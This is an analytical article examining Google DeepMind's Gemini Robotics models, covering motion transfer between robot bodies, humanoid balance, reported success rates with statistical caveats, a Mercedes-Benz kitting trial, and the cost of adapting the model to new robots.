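Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe a new architecture and a new training recipe called "Motion Transfer." The recipe is meant to let the model learn from different robots and other sources of data, and form a single understanding of motions and their physical effects. They write that it aligns the robots' different bodies and extracts what they have in common.

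Google DeepMind discloses little else about motion transfer. It doesn't explain how the model represents a movement, what training optimizes for or how the method aligns two robots' bodies. It also doesn't give the size of the network or the number of hours recorded on each robot, describing the datasets only as large for ALOHA 2, moderate for the Franka arms and scarce for Apollo. Outside researchers could use the published descriptions to reproduce the main idea of Qwen-RobotManip's camera-based movements or Cloak's hidden grippers, but not motion transfer.

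The team writes that its changes to the architecture already allow the model to learn from videos of people and from synthetic videos, without labels for the movements. A video of a hand hanging up a roll of tape contains no joint angles, so the model has to infer the motion from how the picture changes. It could do this by learning a compact code for whatever turns one frame into the next, and then learning how each robot's commands produce that change. The same code could represent similar motions of a human hand and a gripper. This would fit the description of aligning bodies, but it is a guess, and Google DeepMind may be doing something quite different.

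### Adding more robots, then adding motion transfer

To find out what had improved version 1.5, Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared three ways of training it: on one robot's data without motion transfer, on all three robots' data without motion transfer, and on all three robots' data with it. Writing S for a model's average score, the comparison separates two gains:

gain from other robots' data = S(all robots, without) − S(one robot, without)
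gain from motion transfer = S(all robots, with) − S(all robots, without)

The score measures progress through a task, from 0 for no progress to 1 for finishing. The team tested competing models in turn on the same robot in the same place, so that a change of lighting or a worn gripper would affect all of them. More than 90% of test runs during development were in simulation, but the published comparisons used real robots.

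The tests covered familiar tasks and four kinds of change. The first was visual, such as a new background. The second was a change of instruction, such as a spelling mistake or a switch to Spanish. The third required the robot to adapt its movements, for example to an object of a different shape. The fourth and broadest kind combined these changes in a new task and a new setting. ALOHA 2 had 20 familiar tasks and 85 with changes. The Franka arms had 44 tasks and Apollo had 24, not counting the tests of wholly new tasks.

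Data from other robots generally improved the scores, and motion transfer increased the benefit. The team doesn't give the size of either gain in its written account. The gain from motion transfer is better evidence for the method, because both models in that comparison had data from the same robots. The gain from adding other robots' data could come partly from having more data of any kind.

The team doesn't report a fourth model, trained on one robot with motion transfer, which would have made the experiment more informative. If motion transfer also improved a model trained only on ALOHA 2 data, some of the gain would come from better training in general and not from sharing between robots.

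Google DeepMind gives figures for the finished version 1.5 on its product page. The page doesn't name the robot, but it is almost certainly ALOHA 2, because the technical report compares the same three models only on that robot. The average scores were:

| Condition | Progress score |
|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.83 |
| Visual changes | 0.81 |
| Changed instructions | 0.76 |
| New task in a new setting | 0.70 |
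| Changed actions | 0.54 |

A new background barely affected the model's performance, but it did much worse when it had to move differently. Some of the action tests required it to combine movements it had learned separately, such as turning several short pushes into one long push to move a drink across the table. The model's ability to see and understand seems to have generalised further than its ability to move. The team acknowledges that version 1.5 was no more dexterous than its predecessor.

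### Tasks that only another robot had practised

A more direct test of sharing is to give a robot a task for which only another robot has training data. ALOHA 2's recordings mostly show work on a tabletop, with little vertical movement. The Franka arms' recordings include hanging tools on a vertical panel and taking them down. The researchers therefore asked ALOHA 2 to hang tape, belts and headphones on a wall, and to unplug cables. They expected a model trained only on ALOHA 2's recordings to fail at these tasks.

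They built similar tests for the other two robots. The Franka arms had to open drawers and close a pear-shaped container, both of which ALOHA 2 had done, and pack things such as socks into a bag. Apollo had to push a door aside, close a drawer and wipe a toy pear with a towel, again using skills from ALOHA 2's data. In every case, the model had trained on the robot and on the task, but never on that robot doing that task.

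| Robot tested | Source of the task data | Tasks | Robot's own data | Effect of adding other robots' data | Effect of adding motion transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA 2 | Franka | 10 | Large | Small | Clear improvement |
| Franka | ALOHA 2 and Apollo | 11 | Moderate | Improvement | Further improvement |
| Apollo | ALOHA 2 | 7 | Scarce | Largest improvement of the three | Less pronounced |

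As expected, models trained on a single robot did badly throughout. The ALOHA 2 result is the most interesting. The training data included recordings of the Franka arms hanging up tools, but these did little for ALOHA 2 until the team added motion transfer. Before that, the model resembled several separate policies stored in one file. This is fairly good evidence that motion transfer does more than pool data.

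The pattern was reversed on Apollo. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest that motion transfer may be less able to align bodies as different as a humanoid and a pair of table-mounted arms. That is plausible, but Apollo also had the least data of its own, so the experiment can't show whether the cause was its body or its lack of data. Comparing ALOHA 2 with a version trained on a small fraction of its recordings would have helped. If the humanoid's shape is the obstacle, that is a problem for the plan to control any robot, because motion transfer would help least between robots with very different bodies.

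The scores include partial credit, so a robot can score highly without finishing a task. In the tape task, ALOHA 2 earned 0.1 for reaching the tape, 0.2 for grasping it, 0.8 for moving it towards the hook, 0.9 for trying to hang it and 1 for succeeding. A robot that tried to hang the tape on every attempt and always failed would score 0.9 with a success rate of zero. Apollo earned half a point for touching the door it was supposed to push. For this reason the team also reports success rates, and it states that the transferred skills led to finished tasks as well as partial progress. The written account doesn't give the number of times each robot attempted each task, so it is hard to judge how much the results might change if the tests were repeated.

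The 28 tasks also differed in how new they were. The researchers included some easy packing tasks for the Franka arms to see whether motion transfer would improve simple work as well. Dropping a ball into a bag is much easier for a robot that can already pick things up than opening a drawer is for one that has never pulled a knob, so we can learn little about the harder tasks from an average over both kinds.

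Parada (2025) makes a stronger claim in the release announcement, *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, writing that tasks only ALOHA 2 had seen in training "also just work" on Apollo and the Franka arms, and vice versa. The benchmark doesn't fully support this. It didn't test ALOHA 2 on skills from Apollo, or Apollo on skills from the Franka arms, which are two of the six possible directions. The partial scores and the weaker effect on Apollo are also hard to reconcile with "just work".

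The larger limitation is that all three robots were in the training data, so these results don't show that the model would control a fourth kind of robot.

Google DeepMind's wording obscures the difference between transferring skills to new robots and transferring them between robots the model has trained on. In its first technical report, in March 2025, the company named zero-shot cross-embodiment transfer as a long-term aim and defined it as applying skills immediately to *novel* robots. Six months later, Abdolmaleki and colleagues reported zero-shot transfer between robots that the model had trained on. That result did not meet the earlier aim, but it was progress, particularly for the humanoid. RT-2-X had already transferred skills between two trained robots in the Open X-Embodiment experiments, but both were single arms.

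### Writing out the next step before moving

Version 1.5 can also write short notes before the robot moves, which Google DeepMind calls thinking. Parada gives the example of a robot sorting laundry by colour. The model first works out that white clothes go in the white bin and the rest in the black one. It then chooses a step, such as putting the red sweater in the black bin, and may also describe the motion, such as moving the sweater closer to make it easier to pick up. Each note becomes part of the model's input, so the movements that follow depend on it.

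In a precursor to this, researchers fine-tuned a copy of the first version to predict the path each arm would take over the next second, and the decoder turned those paths into movements. In one test, the robot had to sort a toy mouse into the pile of matching mice, an instruction unlike any in its robot data. The copy succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 29% for the ordinary model. However, the copy had received extra training, so the difference doesn't come only from predicting paths.

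The test in version 1.5 better isolated the effect of thinking, because the team could switch it on and off in the same model. The test used 31 multi-step tasks spread across the three robots. Some instructions gave the order of the steps, such as opening the middle drawer, then the left, then the right, while others gave only a goal, such as packing all the gifts. With thinking on, the robots made what the team called a sizable improvement in progress on the tasks.

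Abdolmaleki and colleagues attribute the gain to how thinking divides the problem. Going straight from "sort the clothes" to joint movements is hard, and robot data contains relatively few examples of it. Turning the goal into short written steps draws on what Gemini already learned from text and images. The model then only has to connect a simple phrase, such as moving the gripper to the left, with a movement. This explanation makes sense, though the experiment doesn't show why thinking helps.

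Thinking also appeared to help the model notice when a step had finished or failed. In one recording, Apollo picks up a tennis ball, and the written step changes from picking up the ball to putting it in a bag, without a separate program checking the grasp. Later, a water bottle slips from Apollo's right hand and lands near its left. The next written step is to pick it up with the left hand.

The team argues that people can read these notes to predict what the robot will do, which would make it safer to work with. This is promising, but the team supports it only with examples. They don't measure how often a movement matches the note before it, which an operator would need to know before relying on the notes to stop a robot in time. They also don't report how much writing the notes slows the robot down.

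The notes may also help robots with different bodies share skills. A phrase such as "left arm moves forward" applies equally well to ALOHA 2, the Franka arms and Apollo, even though each needs different joint commands to carry it out. The team measured the effect of thinking on tasks with several steps, but didn't compare thinking on and off in the transfer tests, so its contribution to sharing is unknown.

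Thinking didn't make the VLA a good planner. On eight longer tasks, some of which required a web search or remembering how a desk had looked, the VLA alone made at most 44% progress. When the separate ER model planned the steps, progress was often close to 80%. The VLA is the smaller of the two models, and Google DeepMind optimised it mainly for producing movements.

### What carried over to versions 2 and 2.5

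Version 2 extended the single checkpoint from Apollo's upper body to all of Apollo 2, and to hands with many more joints than a gripper. Google DeepMind also advertises control of a humanoid from feet to fingertips on its product page for version 2.5. These differences between bodies are much larger than the one between ALOHA 2 and the Franka arms, which both have two arms and simple grippers.

Parada writes that On-Device 2 uses the motion transfer method from version 1.5. The release post doesn't specify whether the main VLA uses it too, although it would be strange to keep the method only in the small model. The post also doesn't include a new comparison of results with and without motion transfer. In 2025 the method helped least on the humanoid, and the post doesn't show whether Google DeepMind has since improved the method for humanoids or only collected more recordings of them.

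## Controlling legs, hands and grippers: how it works and how often it succeeds

Google DeepMind reports that version 2 picked things up from a table or shelf about 70% of the time when it controlled the whole humanoid. It did about as well with simple grippers but failed at most of the fine work it tried with five-fingered hands. Version 2.5 did much better on selected tasks in November 2026 and reached a 96% success rate in a trial on car production lines, though Google DeepMind has disclosed little about how it ran that trial.

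### Why legs make handling harder

An arm bolted to a table always starts from the same place, so its joint angles are enough to work out where its hand is. A humanoid's ankles can tilt, so the position of its hand also depends on how far its body is leaning. If the hand is 1.2 m from the ankles and the body leans by one degree, the hand moves about 2 cm (1.2 × π/180 ≈ 0.021 m) even if the arm joints don't move. That can be enough to miss the handle of a watering can. The camera in the robot's head moves too, so the handle appears to shift in the image even though it hasn't moved.

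This causes problems even when a robot is working at a table. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with the Unitree G1 humanoid by researchers at Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the University of California, Berkeley. The robot used its whole body to balance throughout, which kept changing the camera's view, the position of the hands and the way the fingers touched objects. In one task it steadied a cup carrier with one hand and inserted a bottle with the other. A small movement of the torso could make the bottle tilt, hit the carrier or miss it.

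Moving the arms also affects balance. A robot standing still stays up only while its centre of mass is above its feet or the ground between them. Suppose a 70 kg humanoid holds a 2 kg watering can 0.6 m in front of its body. The can moves the combined centre of mass forward by 2 × 0.6 / 72 ≈ 1.7 cm. If the arms weigh 10 kg together and stretching them out moves their own centre of mass forward by 0.3 m, they add another 10 × 0.3 / 72 ≈ 4.2 cm. The total of about 6 cm is a good part of the distance from the ankles to the toes, so the robot has to lean back or take a step.

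Walking leaves less room for error, because the robot spends part of each step on one foot. It also leaves little time. A crude model of a standing robot is a stiff pole hinged at the ankle, with all its mass at height h. If nothing corrects it, a small lean θ₀ grows as

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t / τ), where τ = √(h / g)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and cosh is a function that soon grows almost exponentially. With the mass 0.7 m above the ankle, τ is about 0.27 seconds, and a lean of 1° becomes a lean of 10° in about 0.8 seconds. A humanoid that waits that long for its next command may be falling, whereas a table-mounted arm only loses time.

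### Separate control of the hands and the balance

Engineers can get round this by having a large model decide what the robot should do while a separate controller keeps it upright. Chen and colleagues describe such a setup for Gemini Robotics On-Device, the small VLA, on the G1.

The model receives images from two cameras in the robot's head, one ordinary and one wide-angle. It also receives the joint positions of the upper body, the tilt and direction of the torso, and the height of the robot's base. From these and the instruction it produces an action chunk covering the next 1.6 seconds. For the upper body, the chunk contains target angles for the joints of the arms and hands. For everything below, it contains only how fast to move across the floor, forwards or sideways, and which way to face. In symbols, at each instant the model outputs

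a = (q_arms, q_hands, v_x, v_y, ψ)

where the q terms are joint angles, v_x and v_y are the two walking speeds and ψ is the direction the robot should face.

A separate whole-body controller then turns these targets into commands for every joint, including the legs. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. The VLA processes new images only after the robot has finished the chunk. In the pole model, an uncorrected lean of 1° at the start of a chunk would grow to 10° by halfway through, so the controller has to correct the robot's balance many times before the VLA processes new images.

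The VLA therefore doesn't have to learn balance from demonstrations, which suits a model that began on table-mounted arms. A command such as "forward at 0.3 metres a second" also means the same thing for short legs and long ones, much as an end-effector position means the same thing for different arms.

The drawback is that the VLA doesn't fully determine what the robot does. Chen and colleagues point out that the same chunk can have different physical results depending on how closely the controller follows it, how long the commands take to arrive, how far the joints give way and what the robot is touching. Replacing the controller changes how the robot responds, even if the hardware stays the same. The training examples also reflect how the whole-body controller moves the robot. In the demonstrations, an operator wore a virtual-reality headset and ankle trackers and held two hand controllers,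 and the whole-body controller converted the operator's pose into joint commands.

The commands for the lower body are also narrow, covering where to walk and which way to face but not where to put a foot or how low to crouch. For example, the model could walk the G1 up to a set of shelves but couldn't make it squat to reach the lowest one.

### Whether Apollo 2 works the same way

Google DeepMind hasn't made clear whether the model keeps a robot balanced by itself or relies on a separate controller. Parada's release post for version 2 says the model controls entire humanoids, and it neither mentions a separate balance controller nor rules one out. The product page for version 2.5 advertises a model that "dynamically balances a robot's centre of gravity" so that the robot can step, squat and bend. SiliconANGLE reported that version 2 can adjust the robot's centre of gravity to reduce the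 risk of falls.

It seems more likely that the model chooses a posture and leaves a faster program to hold it than that one network does everything. Read literally, these descriptions suggest a single network, but a company could use the same words for either design. The first Gemini Robotics took about a quarter of a second to get from a camera image to a finished chunk, which is nearly as long as τ in the pole model. Horizon Robotics used a separate program to track the whole body's motion when it adapted HoloBrain-0.5 to the G1. Two of the researchers behind CLIFT, Peng Xu and Jinyu Xie, work at Google DeepMind, and Parada's post lists both among the team for version 2. None of this is proof, since CLIFT used a different model on a different robot. If Apollo 2 has a second layer, that layer must accept more than two speeds and a direction, because The Next Web describes the robot bending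 down to put the watering can on the bottom shelf.

Whether the VLA handles balance itself or relies on a separate controller affects what "one model for any robot" would mean for a company that builds humanoids. With a separate controller, Google DeepMind's model would work on a new humanoid only after someone had built and tuned a balance controller for that body. If the VLA handles balance itself, it would have to learn how the new body falls and recovers, and few companies would want to collect examples of falls on an expensive prototype.

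### How often version 2 succeeded

Humanoid Guide gives the following figures from the charts in Google DeepMind's release. It calls them accuracy, which presumably means the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Hardware | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
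| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The text of Parada's post doesn't give the number of attempts behind these figures, but 25 per task is a reasonable guess. All five scores for the SharpaWave hands are multiples of 4%, as they would be if the robot had tried each task 25 times. If it had tried each task 100 times, all five scores would be multiples of 4% only about once in a thousand cases.

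If the guess is right, the scores are imprecise. A standard way to estimate the range of true success rates that fit a result is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For screwing in a bulb, p = 0.36 and n = 25 give a range of roughly 20% to 55%. The range is about 17% to 52% for the dustpan and 27% to 63% for the trash bag. These ranges overlap so much that the order of the four weakest tasks means very little. The range for unscrewing a bulb, 75% to 98%, is clearly higher.

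The same reasoning applies to the Inspire hands, but less securely. The smallest numbers of attempts that could produce 76.3% for the shelf and 45.7% for the floor are 38 and 35, with 29 and 16 successes. If those were the actual counts, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred experiments. The eight-point gap between shelf and table could easily be chance. It makes sense that the floor would be hardest, since the robot has to bend at the hips and knees, hold that posture and reach past its legs.

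The charts cover picking things up with the whole body, not how often Apollo 2 completes a chore like the one with the watering can. The text of the post gives no rate for that chore or for falls. If a robot picked up the can 68.4% of the time and then put it in the right place 90% of the time (an invented figure), it would finish about 62% of its attempts. Parada acknowledges that the robots also need to move faster.

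### Hands compared with grippers

The grippers look better than the hands in these figures. The Franka Duo scored 74.2% for general pick and place and 78.9% in another category, while the SharpaWave hands failed more often than they succeeded in four tasks out of five. This is probably because the hands' 44 joints are much harder to control than a pair of grippers. Each finger can also block the camera's view of the others, and a person steering 44 joints remotely probably produces clumsier demonstrations than one who only opens and closes a gripper.

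But the two machines were doing different jobs, so the results don't show that a hand is worse than a gripper at the same task. Nobody reported how often the Franka Duo could screw in a bulb, though most people would expect it to succeed rarely. In the Cloak experiments, a five-fingered hand that opened and closed like a gripper did nearly as well as real grippers on simple chores. The difficulty begins when the fingers have to do separate things, and that ability is the main reason to buy such a hand.

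The two light-bulb tasks suggest that the hard part may be getting the thread to catch. Both require the fingers to turn a bulb, let go and take hold again, which the model can evidently do. When a robot unscrews a bulb, the thread is already engaged. To screw one in, it has to bring the bulb to the socket at the right angle, press gently and notice whether the thread has caught. It probably detects this more by force than by sight, because the hand hides the socket. This is one interpretation of two scores, but it fits the earlier evidence that contact is harder to learn than hand position.

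Google DeepMind's product page for version 2 advertises screwing in a light bulb and tying knots as examples of the model's new dexterity. By the company's figures, the robot screwed in the bulb in slightly more than a third of attempts and tied the trash bag in less than half.

On-Device 2 adapts to new two-armed robots through further training. According to Google DeepMind's model card, this training raised its success rate to at most 53.3% on the SO101 and 75.6% on the Dexmate. Both robots were new to the model before this training, so these rates can't be compared directly with the main VLA's rates on robots it had probably trained on.

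### What version 2.5 improved

Google DeepMind tested version 2.5 on more than 200 tasks. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% in relative terms, depending on the type of task, and speed rose by 20% to 30%, according to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). According to a separate Phoenix report, these are laboratory results, and the tasks included serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette.

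A relative gain is the improvement divided by the old rate:

relative gain = (new rate − old rate) / old rate

A rise from 40% to 80% is therefore a gain of 100%, and a rise from 50% to 65% is a gain of 30%. A buyer can't learn much from the range about how often the robot will succeed, because the reports don't include the old average for each type of task. But no success rate can exceed 100%, so any type of task on which the rate doubled must have started at 50% or less.

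The speeds are relative too. A robot that works 20% to 30% faster needs about 46 to 50 seconds for a job that used to take a minute. Without the original times, we can't compare the robot's speed with a person's.

Phoenix lists seven tasks with the rates before and after:

| Task | Earlier model | Version 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
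| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Brush rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold a pair of trousers | 0% | 40% |

These are large improvements, and several involve tools or soft materials such as cloth and ribbon, which are hard for robots because they change shape when handled. They are also untypical. In relative terms, the mug task improved by 159% and the pastry task by 1,900%, both far above the range for whole types of task. The relative gain is undefined for the five tasks that started at zero, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. Google DeepMind evidently chose examples on which the new model had improved most.

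Rises from zero are also hard to interpret without knowing each model's training data. If the earlier model trained on demonstrations of closing toolboxes and still never managed it, version 2.5's 93% reflects a much better way of learning. If only version 2.5 trained on them, the rise mainly shows that recordings of a task help a model learn that task. Phoenix's reports refer to the earlier model only as a baseline and don't give either model's training data for the seven tasks.

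These figures also can't be compared directly with July's. Version 2 scored 32% on July's dustpan task with the SharpaWave hands, but the baseline in the new tests scored zero at brushing rubbish into a dustpan, so the robot, the task or the model must have been different. Phoenix reports that version 2.5 still runs on both Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands and the Franka Duo with grippers, but doesn't specify which robot performed which of the seven tasks. The figures therefore don't show that five-fingered hands have improved from 32% to 52% with a dustpan.

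Part of the improvement may have come from practice in simulation. During development, Google DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon, one of its general models, to turn images of real scenes into realistic virtual copies and generate thousands of variations for the robot to practise on. The team combined this practice with real demonstrations to help the robot adapt faster to new places and objects. They also used Argon to suggest causes of failed attempts from videos, and tested possible fixes in simulation and on real robots.

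Simulated practice could ease the shortage of robot data. A team that has recorded one toolbox on one table can generate the same toolbox in many positions and lighting conditions without needing a robot and an operator each time. Simulation is less reliable for contact, since a virtual trouser leg has to crumple and slide like a real one. Phoenix does not compare models trained with and without the simulated practice, so it is unknown how much the practice contributes.

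Google DeepMind's marketing is ahead of its results. In July, Parada said the team was still working towards human-level dexterity. On its product page, the company advertises that version 2.5 "unlocks human-level dexterity" with 22-jointed hands and with grippers, but the model folded a pair of trousers on only 40% of attempts, which seems poor by human standards. In July, Kanishka Rao, a member of the Gemini Robotics team, thought true dexterity was still distant, The Next Web reported. Rao also said that robots learn less efficiently than people. Version 2.5 has narrowed the gap since then, but Rao's assessment still fits the published results better than the product page does.

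### The trial at Mercedes-Benz

In the most practical test so far, Google DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz tried Gemini Robotics 2.5 on working car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, according to 凤凰网. *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Abel, 2026), on the Argentine site AgendAR, also places the trial in those two countries.

The job was kitting, which means collecting the parts for a vehicle in advance so that workers on the line have the right ones in the right order. Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts in the sequence the line required and put each in its place in a sorted container. The ER model kept track of the whole job while version 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Together they had a success rate of 96%.

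When Mercedes-Benz announced its partnership with Apptronik in March 2024, it planned for the earlier Apollo to bring parts to workers on the line and inspect components, and later to deliver boxes of kitted parts, according to Axios' *Humanoid robots are joining Mercedes' assembly line* (2024). The 2026 trial covered the picking and sorting, and the published accounts don't show Apollo 2 carrying the finished kits to the line. The robot may not have walked at all, because Apollo 2 comes in versions with legs and with wheels, according to Robotics 24/7's *Apptronik unveils Apollo 2 humanoid robot, opens Robot Park*, and the reports of the trial don't specify which one the companies used. The 96% is therefore evidence about the robot's arms and hands, but not about its balance.

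It also doesn't test how the model performs in an unfamiliar workplace. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of post-training (further training after the main training) and fell very little when the robot moved to the real line, 凤凰网 reports. Robotics 24/7 adds that Apptronik had set up data collection at customers including Mercedes-Benz, and that the recordings help to train the Gemini Robotics models. So the model had been trained on the robot, probably on the job, and possibly on recordings from the customer's own plants. Most companies would deploy a robot this way. The small drop on the real line is encouraging, because factory light, noise and wear often disrupt systems that worked in the laboratory, but Cardenas gave no figures for it.

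Phoenix points out that Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed how long the task took, how many trials there were or how fast the line was moving. A 96% success rate could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000. By the Wilson formula, the true rate could be anywhere from 80% to 99% in the first case, but only from about 95% to 97% in the second. Even a robot that is right 96% of the time is of little use if it takes three minutes to handle each bracket and the line needs one every minute.

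It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the 96% refers to single parts or complete kits. The difference is large because one wrong part spoils a kit. If each part is right first time with probability p, independently of the others, a kit of n parts is right first time with probability pⁿ. The table uses hypothetical kit sizes because the companies haven't published the real one.

| Success per part | 5-part kit | 10-part kit | 20-part kit |
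|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 82% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

If the robot handles 96% of parts correctly, a third of the ten-part kits would contain an error. To get 99% of kits right, it would need to handle 99.9% of parts correctly, cutting its errors from one part in 25 to one in 1,000. If the 96% refers to whole kits instead, the robot is handling about 99.6% of parts correctly and is much closer to what a factory needs. One commenter quoted by Phoenix wrote that on an assembly line the remaining 4% is what matters.

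Retrying failed parts can reduce errors even without better hands. Suppose the robot succeeds on 96% of single attempts at a part, and the ER model detects every failure and triggers one more try with the same chance of success. The rate per part rises to 1 − 0.04² = 99.84%, and 98.4% of ten-part kits come out right. A retry helps when the robot drops a bracket within reach, but not when a part falls under the bin or the planner misidentifies a wrong bracket as the right one. The trial's 96% may already include second attempts, in which case it reflects most of this gain.

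In the interview *Apptronik CEO on Apollo 3, Robot Park, and Google DeepMind*, Cardenas uses the word "product" only for Apollo 3, the current robot's successor, and calls even that an early one. The Mercedes-Benz trial was a proof of concept. Before relying on the robot, a factory would need to know how often a person had to step in and how long the line waited each time.

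## Adapting the model to a robot it has never controlled

Gemini Robotics needs recordings from a new robot and a round of fine-tuning before it can do much with that robot. In Google DeepMind's tests on two such robots, the fine-tuned On-Device 2 model succeeded in about half of its attempts on one and three quarters on the other. A research team raised an earlier On-Device model's success rate on a humanoid to 96% or more by letting it practise. In both cases the recordings were for particular tasks, so the work required probably increases with each task the owner adds.

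### What the owner does and what Google DeepMind supplies

Suppose a company has bought a two-armed robot and wants it to put the watering can on the lower shelf. The company first has to join Google DeepMind's trusted tester programme, which gives access to most of the functions in the *Safari SDK*, its software kit for developers.

| Step | The company's part | Google DeepMind's part |
|---|---|---|
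| Connect cameras and motors | Write the program that reads the robot's sensors and drives its joints | Software that links a robot to the model, with examples for ALOHA |
| Define the movement format | Decide which number drives which joint, in what units and how often | The same ALOHA examples, as a pattern to copy |
| Record demonstrations | Steer the robot through the task many times | Software that logs the recordings |
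| Fine-tune | Upload the recordings and choose which to use | The training itself |
| Test | Run the new checkpoint on the robot and count successes | Software to run the model, and a simulator |
| Correct | Find out why attempts failed, then fix the robot or record more | Another round of training |

The company has to settle the movement format before it records anything. If it later swaps the order of two joints, the model will learn the wrong movements from the old recordings.

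To start the training, a developer runs a command with a task ID and a date range, which together select the recordings to use. The company can then download the fine-tuned checkpoint and run it on the robot. It can also test the model in MuJoCo, Google DeepMind's physics simulator, but if no virtual copy of the robot exists, someone has to build one first.

Correction is the hardest step to plan for because one failure can have several possible causes. If the robot keeps missing the watering can's handle, someone may have knocked a camera out of place, the motors may be responding late, or the recordings may include too few examples with the can in that position. More demonstrations would fix only the last problem.

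### What "fewer than 200 examples" means

Parada claims that On-Device 2 can adapt with fewer than 200 examples, even to two-armed robots with drastically different shapes, sensors and degrees of freedom. The text of the release post gives no success rates and doesn't define "example".

An "example" is almost certainly one demonstration. In *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, the announcement of the first On-Device model, Parada (2025) wrote that the model could learn a new task from 50 to 100 "demonstrations", and the accompanying chart's caption refers to fewer than 100 "examples".

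Google DeepMind's model card for On-Device 2 gives success rates for two of the three robots in the post. The company fine-tuned both generations of the model on increasing amounts of data and plotted the results.

| Robot | Model | Success with least data | Success with most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO101 | First On-Device | 0% | 6.7% |
| SO101 | On-Device 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Dexmate | First On-Device | 13.3% | 33.3% |
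| Dexmate | On-Device 2 | 24.4% | 75.6% |

The new model is clearly better at learning to control a new robot. Domae and colleagues also asked developers to publish this kind of curve, which plots success against the amount of data. But the text of the card doesn't name the tasks, so a buyer can't tell whether the SO101 failed half the time at an easy task, such as stacking blocks, or a hard one, such as tying knots.

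The tests may also have been small. The SO101 scores are all multiples of one fifteenth and the Dexmate scores are multiples of one forty-fifth, which would fit 15 attempts on the SO101 and 45 on the Dexmate. If so, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for On-Device 2's success rate would be 30% to 75% on the SO101 and 61% to 86% on the Dexmate. Even then, chance would be unlikely to explain its lead over the first model.

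The higher 2025 figures are for new tasks, presumably on ALOHA, the only robot for which Google DeepMind had trained the first On-Device model. After fewer than 100 demonstrations, that model averaged about 68% on seven tasks, including zipping a lunch box, drawing a card and pouring salad dressing. The larger Gemini Robotics model reached 80% and the best earlier on-device model about 53%. On robots it had never controlled, the On-Device model scored 6.7% and 33.3%. The tasks may not have been equally hard, but the size of the drop suggests that learning to control a new robot is much harder than learning a new task on a familiar one.

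Parada reported that Google DeepMind had adapted the first model to two new robots, a pair of Franka arms that folded a dress and assembled an industrial belt, and the Apollo humanoid, which handled objects it had not seen before. The announcement does not give success rates or the number of demonstrations for either robot.

### What the recordings cost

Two hundred demonstrations of one minute each take 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours, to record. This fits the "few hours of data" in Parada's post. The time a company has to pay for is longer, because someone has to put the can back after each attempt and some attempts go wrong. In general,

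hours = K × N × (d + r) / (60 × s)

where K is the number of tasks, N the number of usable demonstrations for each, d the length of a demonstration in minutes, r the time to reset the scene and s the share of attempts good enough to keep. If a reset takes half a minute and four attempts in five are usable (both invented figures), 200 demonstrations take 200 × 1.5 / (60 × 0.8) ≈ 6.3 hours.

The cost depends most on K. If 200 demonstrations are enough to adapt the model to the robot, and it can then use all its existing skills, the company pays for 6.3 hours of demonstrations once. If each task needs its own 200, ten tasks take about 63 hours, or nearly eight working days of steering a robot by remote control.

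The evidence suggests that each task needs its own set of demonstrations. In the model card, Google DeepMind measures the data in average hours per task, and the training command takes a task ID. Some learning probably carries over, since a model that has learned how an SO101's elbow bends doesn't need to relearn it for the next task. Google DeepMind could show how much carries over by reporting how many demonstrations the tenth task on a new robot needs.

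Hard tasks may also need far more than 200 demonstrations. Folding an origami fox took thousands, even on ALOHA 2, a robot that the first Gemini Robotics model had already been trained extensively to control.

### Practice without access to the model's parameters

Besides being expensive, demonstrations mostly show a skilled operator doing the task properly, so they include few of the awkward positions the robot will get into. If a bottle slips a little in the robot's grip, the model may have no example of how to recover. One answer is to have the robot practise and learn from its own attempts.

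Engineers usually do this with reinforcement learning, adjusting the model's parameters to make successful movements more probable. On-Device customers can't do that, because they submit recordings and get back a fine-tuned policy without being able to inspect or change its parameters or see the probabilities it assigns to movements. Chen and colleagues worked around this in CLIFT, published in July 2026, by putting the lessons from practice into the training data, the one thing a customer controls.

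The team used the 2025 preview of the first On-Device model, not On-Device 2, with the Unitree G1 humanoid. They recorded two hours of demonstrations for each of three tasks and had the model fine-tuned on them. Then they ran the resulting policy 100 times on each task and recorded the outcomes.

The researchers then scored every moment of those attempts. A person chose the better recording in each of 100 pairs, considering clean grasps, smooth motion and safe contact as well as success. GPT-5.5, a general AI model from OpenAI, then rated still images from each recording from 0 to 100. It rated each recording 12 times, and its ratings varied. The researchers kept the sets of ratings that agreed best with the person's choices and used them to train a smaller model to score all later attempts automatically.

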